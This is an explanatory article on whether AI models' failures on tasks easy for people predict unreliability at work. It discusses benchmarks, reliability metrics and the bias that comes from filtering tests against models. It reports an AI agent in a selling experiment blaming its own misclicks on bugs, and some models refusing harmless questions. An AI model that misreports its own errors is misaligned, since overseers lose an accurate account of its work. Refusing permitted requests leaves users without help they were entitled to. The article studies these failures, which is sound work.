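# Do AI failures on tasks that are easy for people predict unreliability in real work?

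## What would it mean for an easy-task failure to predict errors at work?

AI models reached gold-medal standard at the world finals of the main university programming contest in 2025, and in 2026 they helped to make computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about the equations of fluid flow. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a test made of questions that people find simple. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs, four of which have no steam rising from them, and models of the same generation from more than one company miscounted those four. Should that worry someone who is about to hand such a model the company accounts?

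A language model is a program that produces text. Developers build one by training a very large neural network to predict the next word across a vast amount of writing, then training it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Many current models also take in images. An agent is a model that works through many steps with tools such as a browser, a terminal or files. Researchers mostly use benchmarks to measure what a model can do. A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions with known answers, and researchers report the share that the model gets right.

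It is easy to read too much into that share. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) complains that AI researchers report benchmark results as if they were the ability itself, so that a high score on mathematics questions becomes "the model can do mathematics". Users care about the ability because they want help with tasks such as filing taxes. People can make the same mistake with low scores, concluding from failed riddles that a model cannot reason, and then that it will make errors in accounting, when each conclusion needs its own evidence.

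### Three kinds of easy test

A human-easy task is one that most people without special training solve quickly and correctly. Most of the well-known AI failures on these tasks come from three kinds of test.

A trick question has wording or irrelevant detail that suggests a wrong answer common sense would reject. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) collects a hundred of them. In one, a boat needs repair, the repair dock is 100 metres along the shore, and the model must say whether to walk or sail there. The right answer is to sail, because the boat has to be at the dock to be repaired. A model that recommends walking has treated the question as one about distance. SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test, includes similar questions.

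An altered puzzle is a well-known problem with one detail changed so that the familiar answer is wrong. In the original trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pulls a lever to divert it towards one person. In an altered version, the five people are already dead, so pulling the lever would kill one person and save nobody. A model that still recommends pulling the lever has answered the original problem instead of the altered one.

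A perceptual probe tests simple visual perception. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the policy researcher Helen Toner recalls that models able to correctly answer about half of a set of PhD-level science questions struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

These failures all look foolish because the tasks are easy for people, but they need not share a cause in the model. A model may miscount mugs because it encodes the image poorly, and may get a trolley problem wrong because it relies too heavily on a familiar version of the text. Neither weakness necessarily has much to do with bookkeeping.

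### The jagged frontier

The usual name for this unevenness is the "jagged frontier". Ethan Mollick and co-authors coined the phrase in a Harvard Business School working paper of September 2023, and Toner credits the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with helping to spread it. The frontier is the boundary around everything a model does well, and it is jagged because tasks that seem equally hard to people fall on both sides. If tasks were hard for models in the same order as for people, the boundary would be smooth, and every task below some level of difficulty would be inside it.

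The experiment behind the phrase tested realistic work tasks, not riddles. Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) describes how some of the 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group worked with GPT-4 and others worked without AI. On a product-launch exercise, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked roughly 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. The consultants without AI did better on a brand-strategy case that required them to reconcile a spreadsheet with hints in interview notes. Of those without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had GPT-4 plus a short introduction to prompting. The model had handled the numbers but missed the hint, and the consultants tended to follow its answer.

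GPT-4 is long out of date, but the idea of jaggedness has lasted, and people often infer too much from it. If a model can succeed at a hard task and still fail an easy one, then failing an easy task doesn't mean it will fail a hard one. Jaggedness explains how a model can fail on the mugs and still prove the theorems, but it doesn't justify treating the mugs as a sample of everything else the model does.

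### Four claims

When people argue about whether easy-task failures "predict" errors at work, they run together at least four claims:

- (a) Models that fail more human-easy tasks are worse at work. This is between-model prediction, and it interests a buyer who has to choose a model.
- (b) A model that fails one human-easy task will fail similar tasks. This is within-model prediction, and it interests somebody who already uses a model and wants to know what to keep away from it.
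- (c) The failure rate on human-easy tests approximates the error rate in use, which would tell a manager how much checking to pay for.
- (d) Whatever causes the failure on the test also operates in work.

Any one of them can be true while the rest are false. Suppose an accounts office tests three models, A, B and C. It gives each model a set of questions that are easy for people, has each model process at least a thousand invoices, and then checks everything by hand. The figures below are invented.

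| What holds | Test failures (A, B, C) | Invoice errors (A, B, C) | Do failures cluster on similar questions? | Same cause in both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only (a) | 10%, 20%, 30% | 1%, 2%, 3% | no | no |
| only (b) | 10%, 20%, 30% | 2%, 3%, 1% | yes | no |
| only (c) | 2.9%, 3.0%, 3.1% | 3.0%, 3.1%, 2.9% | no | no |
| only (d) | 10%, 20%, 30% | 2%, 3%, 1% | no | yes |

When only (a) holds, the office could pick the best model from the easy test alone. But the error rate on the test is ten times the rate on the invoices, and the errors have unrelated causes. The models miscount objects on the test and apply out-of-date tax rules to the invoices. C does worse on both because it is a weaker model overall.

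If only (b) holds, each model fails whenever objects overlap in a picture, so one failure predicts others of the same kind. But these failures give no reason to expect errors on the invoices, which are plain text and contain no overlapping objects.

If only claim (c) holds, two numbers happen to match. That helps the office budget for corrections, but not choose a model or find the errors.

It is less obvious how (d) could hold alone. Suppose all three models sometimes answer the familiar version of a problem instead of the one they were given, both on riddles and on an invoice from a regular supplier whose payment terms have just changed. The lapse is erratic, so a model that fails one altered puzzle may well pass the next. Changed terms are also so rare that other errors determine which model does best on invoices. The same cause then produces errors on both riddles and invoices, but the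 scores don't reveal it.

In practice the claims tend to be true together, since a cause common to test and work would help to make the others true. But evidence for one is not evidence for another. Kelly and colleagues found that a model that fails one of their questions is only slightly more likely to fail close variants of it. That is evidence against a strong form of (b) but does not affect (a). They also kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so their scores are not an everyday error rate, which (c) would require.

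### How to measure a prediction

Claim (a) is about order, so researchers usually test it with a rank correlation. They rank the models by one test, rank them again by another, and take for each model the difference d between its two ranks. For n models without ties, the standard version, Spearman's rho, is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Rho is 1 when the two orders agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. In the first row of the table it is 1. In the other three rows the order on invoices is C, A, B, and rho is −0.5. Three models are too few to show anything, because two random orders of three agree completely one time in six. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) used 23 models to study whether tests of common sense predict performance on other tasks. The paper compares ranks because people use benchmark scores to select models,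 and they need to know whether the models at the top of one list are also at the top of the other.

Criterion validity is how well a test score tracks an outcome people care about outside the test, called the criterion. A high rank correlation between the two is one form of it. Taking criterion validity for granted is dangerous, and *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) borrows a warning from clinical trials, where a biomarker can improve while the patients do worse.

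How much an easy-task failure tells us about work depends on what it has been shown to predict. The eight tasks that Gevers and Daelemans tried to predict are themselves short language tests, on things like sarcasm and indirect requests. A link between one test and another is weaker evidence about work than a link to a realistic simulation of work, which is weaker than a link to errors in real deployment. Evidence is most plentiful for links between tests, scarcer for links to simulations, and scarcest for links to deployment errors.

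Incremental validity is how much a test improves a prediction that already uses other known measures. Among schoolchildren, shoe size predicts reading skill fairly well, but it adds next to nothing if you know the children's ages. General capability, the single dimension on which models that score well on one test tend to score well on others, may play the same role as age. If C fails on both mugs and invoices because it is a weaker model overall, any standard benchmark would have shown the same weakness as the mugs. A human-easy test can therefore have excellent criterion validity but no incremental validity. The usual check is a partial correlation, which compares two scores after removing what other measures explain.

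The last term, reliability, is how consistently a model gives correct results on repeated attempts and on close variants of a task. It needs separate treatment because a language model often gives different answers to the same question. Tang asked each model every trick question ten times. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the higher average, with 74.3% of its attempts correct compared with 70.7% for GPT-5.4. But Haiku was less reliable, getting only 58% of the questions right all ten times, compared with 63% for GPT-5.4.

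Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and pass^k is the chance that all k are correct. If a model answers a question correctly in five of six attempts and we draw four of the six at random, at least one of the four must be correct, so pass@4 is 100%. All four are correct only if the draw leaves out the one failure, which happens in 5 of the 15 possible draws, so pass^4 is 33%.

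This partly explains the contrast between the theorems and the mugs. A proof counts if one attempt out of many succeeds and a person or proof-checking program can recognise it, whereas a miscounted mug gets attention if one attempt out of many fails. The famous successes are therefore closer to pass@k and the famous failures to the reverse of pass^k, but people compare them as if they were scores on one scale. Work includes tasks of both sorts. A programmer with good automatic tests can throw away bad attempts, but a payroll has to be right every month.

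### A warning sign, or an oddity

Coey (2026) observes in *On Jaggedness* that some people judge AI by its best performances and others by its worst, and that the two groups come away with different outlooks. Their disagreement is sharp on tasks that are easy for people.

People who see the boat question as a warning sign stress that the model has the relevant knowledge. Tang's explanation is that models fall back on surface heuristics. A short distance usually means walking, so the model gives that answer even though a stated fact rules it out. The same explanation could apply outside riddles. Professional work includes many cases that look standard except for one detail, such as a lease in the usual wording with one clause changed, or a patient with textbook symptoms who cannot take the textbook drug. A mistake that is obvious in a riddle might go unnoticed in a lease, because people delegate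 the reading they have no time to do themselves. On this view, easy tests are valuable because they expose a kind of error that people would mostly miss elsewhere. The argument is good, but Tang tested only riddles, so extending it to professional work is still a conjecture.

A second argument that easy-task failures predict errors at work does not assume that the two share a cause. *The Shape of AI* (Mollick, 2025) argues that a system is only as functional as its worst components, so even a little jaggedness can stop a brilliant model from doing a whole job. Toner gives the example of an agent running on Google's Gemini in a public experiment where AI models sold merchandise online. The agent reported an unresponsive publish button and other bugs, but nearly all of them were its own misclicks. Its weakness at clicking spoiled a longer task, and it misreported the reason. The example illustrates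 the concern, but it is a single anecdote about models that newer ones have since replaced.

People who see these failures as oddities point out that test makers look for questions that models get wrong and keep them. One could build a similar exam for people from optical illusions and loaded questions, but nobody would use it to hire accountants. Three of the four people who tried one of Kelly and colleagues' loaded questions named a real treaty, although the question was about an event that never happened.

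On this view, nobody at work needs to be told whether to sail a boat to the repair dock, either. When a real job involves a weak spot, users find out quickly and work around it by counting the mugs themselves, for example, or having the model write a few lines of code to count them. A failure does no harm if nobody runs into it or everybody knows how to avoid it. The weak spots also change over time. Mollick reports the writer Tomas Pueyo's view that general improvement in ability will outpace the jaggedness. A model may remain worse at one task than at others and still become better at it than any human.

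The two sides can agree on more than their tone suggests. People who think the failures are harmless can still accept (a), since weaker models do worse at most things, and the case for treating the failures as a warning sign doesn't depend on (c). The two sides disagree about (d), and about whether anyone would notice the same mistake in a work document such as a lease.

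## How often do current models fail tasks that people find easy, and in what pattern?

Failures on easy tasks are hard to count because some of the questions that models get wrong are themselves faulty. When the best models reached about 95% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, many researchers attributed the remaining 5% to mistakes in the answer key and moved on to harder tests.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave several models questions from each of fifteen older tests of skills such as arithmetic, logic, reading and vision, then inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were ambiguous or contradictory, such as one in which ten cow stalls became twenty a sentence later. They called the cleaned tests "platinum benchmarks" because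 a perfect score on them is possible.

Faulty questions and answer keys explain most of the apparent errors on some tests but not on others. They caused 91% of the apparent errors on HotpotQA, a reading test, and 10% on a test of what pronouns refer to. On two sets of word problems, SVAMP and GSM8K, they caused 77% and 48%. The remaining errors were genuine. In one question, a person stirs coffee with a pen and "it" gets full of ink, and most of the models took "it" to be the pen rather than the coffee. When asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first more than 85% of the time.

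Those models are nearly two years old, so their error rates no longer matter much. But anyone who collects questions that AI fails still risks including some whose marked answers are wrong.

### A test built from easy questions

The most detailed count of these failures in current models is Humanity's First Exam, which Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published in November 2026. It has 544 prompts, 316 of them with a picture, in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variants that change names, word order or layout but need the same skill. One family uses pictures of coloured lettering. Its seed asks for the colour of the second letter of every word, and a variant asks for the colour of every vowel.

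The team collected AI blunders that people had shared on X and Reddit, sorted them into 23 narrow skills, and wrote new questions for each skill. They kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple, that people could solve it without expertise, and that a failure would look absurd. Variants went through a similar filter with seven models. Although the questions were selected because models failed them, the exam can still show how failures are distributed.

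The filters left 315 families. Four people then tried each seed with pen and paper, without calculators, web search or copy-and-paste, and got 80.3% of their answers right. The team dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four people had solved the seed. An audit then removed 115 of the remaining 251 for ambiguity, wrong reference answers or variants that no longer matched the original task. That nearly half were removed at this stage supports the worry about faulty questions. On the 136 remaining seeds, people gave the right answer 90.8% of the time, and a typical picture question took them about a minute.

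Each model then answered every prompt six times. The models had no tools, so they could not run code to count letters or crop an image to look closer. The test uses single questions and answers and does not simulate work.

### Sixteen right answers in a row

Kelly and colleagues report several scores for each model, and the headline depends on which one a reader picks. Suppose a model makes n attempts at a prompt and c of them are correct. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, the chances defined in the previous section are

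pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Pass@1 and pass^1 are both c/n, the ordinary accuracy on one attempt. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

Family pass^4 is the pass^4 of all four prompts in a family multiplied together. It estimates the chance that a model gets sixteen attempts right in a row, four at each prompt. Suppose a model answers three of the prompts correctly on all six attempts and the last one on five of six. It has got 23 of 24 attempts right, or 96%. Its pass^4 is 1 on each of the first three prompts and 5/15 on the last, so its family pass^4 is

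1 × 1 × 1 × 5/15 = 33%

If four of the six attempts on the last prompt are correct, the figure falls to 1/15, or 7%. If three or fewer are correct, it falls to zero. Family pass@4, the chance that at least one of the sixteen attempts is right, stays at 100% throughout.

The measure is harsh on purpose. It suits work like the payroll, while someone who asks a question once should look at pass@1.

### How often models fail

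Kelly and colleagues tested eighteen current models from three companies. The table shows eight of them, each at the highest effort setting tested.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
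| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 83.6% | 89.4% | 76.3% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models get 96% to 98% of prompts right on one attempt. Their family pass@4 is 100%, but their family pass^4 ranges from 80.5% to 92.4%. Small differences on one attempt become large ones over sixteen. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on pass@1 and 29.4 points behind on family pass^4. With only 136 families, the margin of error on family pass^4 is plus or minus four to six points for the leaders, so the ranking of models with similar scores is uncertain.

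Across all eighteen models, 95% of failures were wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues also counted refusals as failures, and Anthropic's models sometimes refused harmless questions. Without refusals and a few answers cut off at the length limit, Claude Opus 5.5 would score 67.4% instead of 63.0%.

On a single attempt, twelve of the eighteen models beat the human accuracy of 90.8%, although people answered only the seed questions. Three out of four people asked to list the capital letters in a sentence left one out or added one. People, like models, would get sixteen answers right in a row less often than they would get one right. If errors fell at random, a person with 90.8% accuracy would do so only about 21% of the time. Real errors probably don't fall at random, and Kelly and colleagues never asked people to repeat a question or try its variants, so the true figure is unknown.

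A model can fail a family because it is inconsistent or because there is something it cannot do. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts, and the rest from prompts that it sometimes got right.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, is an exception. Its pass@4 and pass^4 are only 0.4 points apart, so nearly all its errors are on prompts that it fails every time. If the same number of errors fell at random, it would get sixteen in a row right about 70% of the time instead of 92.4%. This concentration improves its score but makes the remaining errors harder to catch. Users can expose erratic errors by asking the question again and comparing the answers, but a model that is wrong every time may repeat the same wrong answer.

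Many of the failures didn't last long. Every prompt had caused at least one model to fail between May and July 2026, but the eighteen models gave no wrong answers to 159 of the 544 in 108 attempts at each. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.2% on family pass^4, compared with 86.9% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The older model was not used to select the questions, so the selection did not directly lower its score.

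### More thinking helps with text

Most current models can reason in writing before they answer, and the user can usually set how much effort they use. More effort often made correct answers more consistent, but it had little effect on family pass@4, which was already close to 100%. Between their lowest and highest settings, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 35.3% to 67.6% on family pass^4, and GPT-6.2 Astra rose from 74.3% to 92.4%. A company that chooses the low setting to save money therefore gets noticeably less reliable answers from the same model.

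Nearly all of the benefit of extra effort was on tasks that a model can work through in words. Extra effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic prompts, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision prompts. Averaged over the eighteen models, the gain was 28.5 points for following awkward constraints, such as a rule about formatting, and 1.9 points for counting objects. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's vision score fell from 62.1% to 47.9% with more effort, though the margins of error are wide.

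A likely reason is that reasoning starts from what the model has perceived. If it has perceived five mugs where there are four, careful reasoning will still give five. Kelly and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the near-zero gains on counting and following arrows.

Gemini 4 Neon scored about the same at both effort settings, so the effect of effort on one model does not reliably predict its effect on another.

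### Failures rarely spread to similar questions

The families make it possible to check within-model prediction. If a model lacked a skill, it should tend to fail all four prompts that need the skill. If each prompt succeeded or failed independently, family pass^4 would simply be pass^4 to the fourth power. For Gemini 4 Carbon that is

0.938⁴ = 77.4%

The actual figure was 80.5%. If the four prompts had always succeeded or failed together, it would have been about 93.8%, so the result is only about a fifth of the way from no clustering to complete clustering.

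Kelly and colleagues give the same finding as an intraclass correlation, which measures how much more alike results are within a family of prompts than across families. It is 0 if results within a family are no more alike than results from different families, and 1 if all four prompts in a family always share the same result. For the top twelve models it was between 0.09 and 0.20. In most families where one of these models failed at all, it failed on exactly one prompt and solved the other three on every attempt. Some of the small correlation may arise because pictures are harder for models, and either all four prompts in a family have them or none do.

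This makes it difficult for a user to learn what a model can't do. Someone who sees a model miscount one bunch of keys might never let it count keys again, even though, on these figures, it would probably count the next bunch correctly. More worryingly, a correct answer on one version gives little assurance about the next.

Within a family of prompts, different models tend to fail the same one. In families where at least three models failed, the worst prompt accounted for an average of 61% of failed attempts, compared with 43% expected by chance. In one spatial family, fifteen of the eighteen models failed the same prompt, and 78 of the 108 attempts at it failed. The other three prompts had eleven failures combined.

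When nearly every model fails a prompt but solves its close variants, the answer key may be wrong. That particular prompt passed a manual check. The team also had Claude Fable 5.2 review the failures, and it flagged only 3% of the wrong answers as possibly correct or defensible. An AI model is an imperfect judge, but faulty questions would have to be far more common than this review suggests to explain the pattern. More likely, something in the particular picture or wording misleads models trained in broadly similar ways. If so, asking a second company's model to check the answer is less of a safeguard than it seems.

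Another visual test gives examples of different models giving the same wrong answer. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) describes questions, developed with the company Scale AI, about what people can gather from a scene at a glance. One question is whether two more books would fit on a pictured library shelf that has gaps in it. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that there was too little space. These examples were picked for display, so they can't show how common such agreement is. One of them is also debatable, because the models said that a traveller in a painting had entered from the lower-left side and the reference answer is the bottom edge.

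### People and models find different things hard

Human difficulty is a bad guide to model difficulty. People did worst on the mathematical and symbolic seeds, with 76% correct, and best on the vision seeds, with 84%. The order was reversed for models, which got 98% on the mathematical and symbolic seeds and 83% on the vision seeds. Across nineteen narrower skills, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Logical deduction was the hardest skill for people, but models made almost no errors on it. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest skills for people and among the hardest for models.

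The negative correlation of −0.64 describes this collection of questions and doesn't establish a general law that whatever is easy for people is hard for AI. The human figures cover all 315 candidate seeds, but the model figures cover only the 136 that survived. The team also wrote every candidate to make models fail, so a logic question had to be tricky to be included, while a counting question could be plain. That would tend to make the logic questions hard for people too.

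In the final exam, the seeds that all four people solved were no easier for models than those that three people solved. Models got 89% right when all four people had solved the seed and 93% right when three had. This is weak evidence against the idea that the failures come mainly from questions that were not really easy, because with only four people per question, the difference between three and four is partly luck.

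### What the wrong answers look like

Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 read one failed answer for each combination of model and prompt that had any, and assign it a cause. Some of these answers were its own. Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the exercise and chose the same cause 84% of the time. The researchers only spot-checked the labels, so the share of failures attributed to each cause is approximate.

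Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Of 303 counting errors, 173 were off by one or had a single element wrong, and objects that overlapped or hid one another were a recurring cause.

The 73% is high partly because 58% of the exam's prompts include a picture. The totals imply that the eighteen models made a visual error on about 12% of their attempts at picture prompts and gave wrong answers on at most about 6% of their attempts at text prompts. The error rate was therefore roughly twice as high for pictures as for text, or somewhat more than twice, which is a smaller difference than the 73% suggests.

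Google's Gemini generated many of the pictures, and oddities in generated images could have caused some failures. But people did better on the vision seeds than on any other kind, so the oddities can't have bothered them much. Google's own models had no advantage, as OpenAI's scored higher on picture prompts.

In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of an altered question or accepted a false premise. This is a share of errors, not the chance that a model falls for an altered puzzle. Estimating that chance would require knowing how many such puzzles the exam contains. Its reasoning and language prompts together make up only 18 of the 136 families.

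Models also made mistakes in simple text procedures, such as reordering a string. Small, cheap models accounted for 111 of these 132 failures. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote down a different one.

A wrong answer does less damage if the model signals doubt. Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives in 39% of the failures examined, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. But hedging is a useful warning only if a model hedges more often when it is wrong, and these figures can't show that because nobody labelled the correct answers for hedging.

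### Trick questions in text

Humanity's First Exam has few trick questions, so SimpleBench is a better source of them. It has more than 200 plain-text questions about space and time, social situations, and wording designed to mislead. The human baseline of 83.7% comes from nine people who answered only some of the questions, according to the research group Epoch AI's page on SimpleBench.

Models have closed most of the gap with people on SimpleBench in about two years. OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, scored 41.7%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached 76.4% in late 2025. By the middle of 2026 the top score was 81.9%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable. People still led by 1.8 points, but that means very little because only nine people were in the comparison. Anthropic has also improved Fable since then, and version 5.2 scored 73.7% on family pass^4 on Humanity's First Exam, up from 49.7% for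 version 5.1. The average person's lead on SimpleBench has therefore probably disappeared.

*Where obvious tasks still break language models*, from the newer project ObviousBench, describes short prompts for more mechanical text tasks, such as counting characters, changing spellings and handling negation. ObviousBench scores correctness separately from format, so a model that gives the right number in a needlessly long sentence still gets credit for counting correctly. The page is a draft, and its results table lists an "example model" and no scores.

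SimpleBench scores are averages over five attempts, so a score of 82% doesn't show whether a model missed the same questions every time or different ones on each attempt.

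## Does a test built from known failures show how often a model errs in ordinary use?

Humanity's First Exam contains only questions that some model had failed, and Kelly and colleagues caution that these are not a uniform sample of everyday queries. The examples in most collections of AI blunders are chosen in a similar way. Such collections help people study failures, but a model's score on one doesn't show how often it will err in ordinary use.

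### Why the score is not an error rate

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that if a model makes any errors, somebody can collect them into a test on which it scores zero. A model that fails one query in a million and a model that fails half would each score zero on a test of their own failures. Models built in much the same way would also score badly, whatever their ability. Even a careful human annotator would score zero on a test made up of questions where they had disagreed with the majority.

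Researchers sometimes forget that a test built from known failures doesn't show how often a model errs in ordinary use. Bowman cites a paper that took low scores on one such test as evidence that language models ignore negation, although people had written the questions specifically to make a model fail.

Test makers still have a good reason to filter for known failures. If a model errs on 0.7% of ordinary queries, a thousand queries will yield about seven errors, which is too few to sort into types.

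To get from a filtered score to an everyday error rate, one needs to know how common such questions are. Take an invented example. A model fails 20% of the questions on a filtered test, questions like these make up 1% of what people really ask, and the model fails 0.5% of everything else. Its overall error rate is

0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.5% = 0.695%

or about 0.7%. The failure rate on the test is nearly thirty times as high. But the result depends heavily on the 1%. The table varies that share and leaves the other two figures alone.

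| Share of real queries like those on the test | Overall error rate | Share of all errors that come from such queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 4% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 29% |
| 5% | 1.5% | 68% |
| 20% | 4.4% | 91% |

A model gets the same test score whether requests like those on the test make up 0.1% of ordinary use or 20%. At 0.1%, a developer could fix every failure of this kind and users would hardly notice, while at 20%, these failures would account for nearly all of the model's errors.

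The share is hard to measure. Usage logs could show how often people ask a model to count objects in a picture, but the 20% would not apply to all those requests, because the test contains only the awkward ones. If counting requests were 5% of queries and one in ten was as awkward as those on the test, the right share would be 0.5%. To learn how many are awkward, somebody would have to run models on a random sample of real queries and check the answers. That would measure the error rate directly, without the test, but pinning down an error rate of 0.7% to within 0.2 points would take about 6,700 checked answers. Kelly and colleagues don't estimate the share for their exam.

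How much a filter distorts the score depends on how strict it is. Humanity's First Exam kept a seed question if models failed it at least once in twenty attempts. A question that each model fails only 2% of the time would still have a one-in-three chance of being kept. The exam therefore includes some questions that models nearly always get right.

Filtering can also affect comparisons between models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, a 2021 paper, found that filtering questions against the strongest models distorted the ranking of models most. Sixteen of the eighteen models that Kelly and colleagues tested were released after the questions were complete, so the questions were not filtered against them. The filtering may still have affected their results indirectly if models inherit weaknesses from their predecessors. Three of the seven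 models used for filtering came from Google, three from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI, whose later models did best. Nobody has measured this effect, but it is probably limited because models from different companies tend to fail the same prompts.

Apart from any filtering, a score depends on which easy tasks the test maker chooses. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 questions covering 17 visual tasks, such as counting the loops in a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models, got 10.6%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small model of about the same age, came last on Humanity's First Exam with 68.7% overall, but to reach that score it must have answered at least 46% of the picture prompts correctly. Both tests use pictures that people find easy, but neither shows how often mid-2026 models misread pictures in general.

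### Are the failures only quirks?

People who regard easy-task failures as oddities also argue that many of them come from a peculiarity in how a model receives or answers a question. Such failures, however common, would not show how well the model does other tasks. The standard example is miscounting the r's in "strawberry".

Software splits text into tokens, which are common chunks of characters, and passes each one to a language model as a number, so the model doesn't receive individual letters. "Strawberry" might become "str", "aw" and "berry". *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) attributes to tokens the many errors that GPT-4o, an older model, made when counting the r's in 7,790 English words. On this account, the task is like asking people to count the letters in a word of a language they speak but can't read.

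Splitting text into tokens causes some of these errors. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) reports that models could not meaningfully count letters in strings split into ordinary tokens, and did better when the letters were separated. But even then, they counted b's more accurately than a's.

Tokenization doesn't make it impossible for a model to count the r's in "strawberry". *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that a given token always contains the same letters. A model could therefore learn that "str" has one r, "aw" none and "berry" two, and add them up.

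*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested whether models' errors depend on how a word is split into tokens, as they should if tokens were the main obstacle. It used seven models and words of four to ten letters. The number of tokens in a word had almost no correlation with whether a model counted a letter correctly (−0.05 on average). Models did somewhat worse on longer words (−0.21) and on words in which the letter occurred more often (−0.31). Tokens mattered more when a model had to say where a letter first appeared. Models were less likely to be right when the token containing that letter was longer (−0.23).

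List counting gives similar results. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), every model counted random strings more accurately than the comparison items, by 7 to 24 percentage points, although each random string took about four times as many tokens. In one check, Qwen 32B answered "12" for 85% of the lists that had eleven items. It tended to give even numbers, which is unrelated to how the text was split into tokens.

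Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, looked inside small open models for the cause of letter-counting errors. The models did little better than guessing at whether a letter occurred once, twice or three times, but a simple classifier could recover the right count from activity in their early and middle layers. The researchers then copied internal activity from a run on one prompt into a run on another to see which parts changed the answer. They found a few components, mostly in the last layers, that lowered the probability of the right count and favoured a wrong one.

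This weakens the quirk argument. If models never received the letters, the failure would matter only for work that involves things like spelling and serial numbers. But a model that computes the right answer and then overrides it has a fault that could in principle affect any task.

These results all come from tests, so they don't show whether the same happens in real work. The models that Datta and colleagues studied date from 2024 and had to answer at once, without spelling out the word. Bowman complained in 2021 that studies of failures lag years behind the best models, and this one does too. GPT-6.2 Astra, which can reason in writing before answering, scored 98.3% on family pass^4 for the mathematical and symbolic prompts in Humanity's First Exam.

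#### Illusions

Another defence compares the failures to visual illusions. Two lines of equal length look unequal when the arrowheads on their ends point in different directions, and nobody concludes that people who see them that way can't drive. The comparison shows that a striking failure can occur alongside general competence. But we trust human drivers because of driving tests and long experience of people on roads. When a company gives a model a new job, there is no such record for the model, and the analogy can't replace one.

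Illusions are also stable: a person who misjudges one pair of lines will misjudge the next, so people can learn when to use a ruler. On Humanity's First Exam, a model that failed one prompt usually solved its close variants, so users can't learn from a failure which prompts to double-check. The comparison with illusions fits better across models, since different models tend to fail the same prompt, much as different people fall for the same illusion.

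#### Competence and performance

A more careful version of the quirk argument uses the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, how that ability shows itself on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of a student who lacks competence but passes by cheating, and another who has the knowledge but fails out of anxiety. Psychologists guard against both overestimating and underestimating competence when they test people. According to the paper, researchers who test language models guard almost entirely against overestimating it.

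Test conditions can hide a model's ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test about characters with false beliefs in which a model could not answer in the required format, but may still have given the right continuation a higher probability. The book also notes that when people are compared with models, the people may get instructions and practice trials that the models don't.

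Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail their exam for lack of capability, because the models solve nearly every family of four prompts at least once in sixteen attempts. This is weak evidence, since a guesser who is right a quarter of the time would get at least one success in sixteen attempts 99% of the time. Isolated failures support the conclusion better. When a model fails one prompt but solves its close variants, it probably has the skill, and something about that prompt causes the failure.

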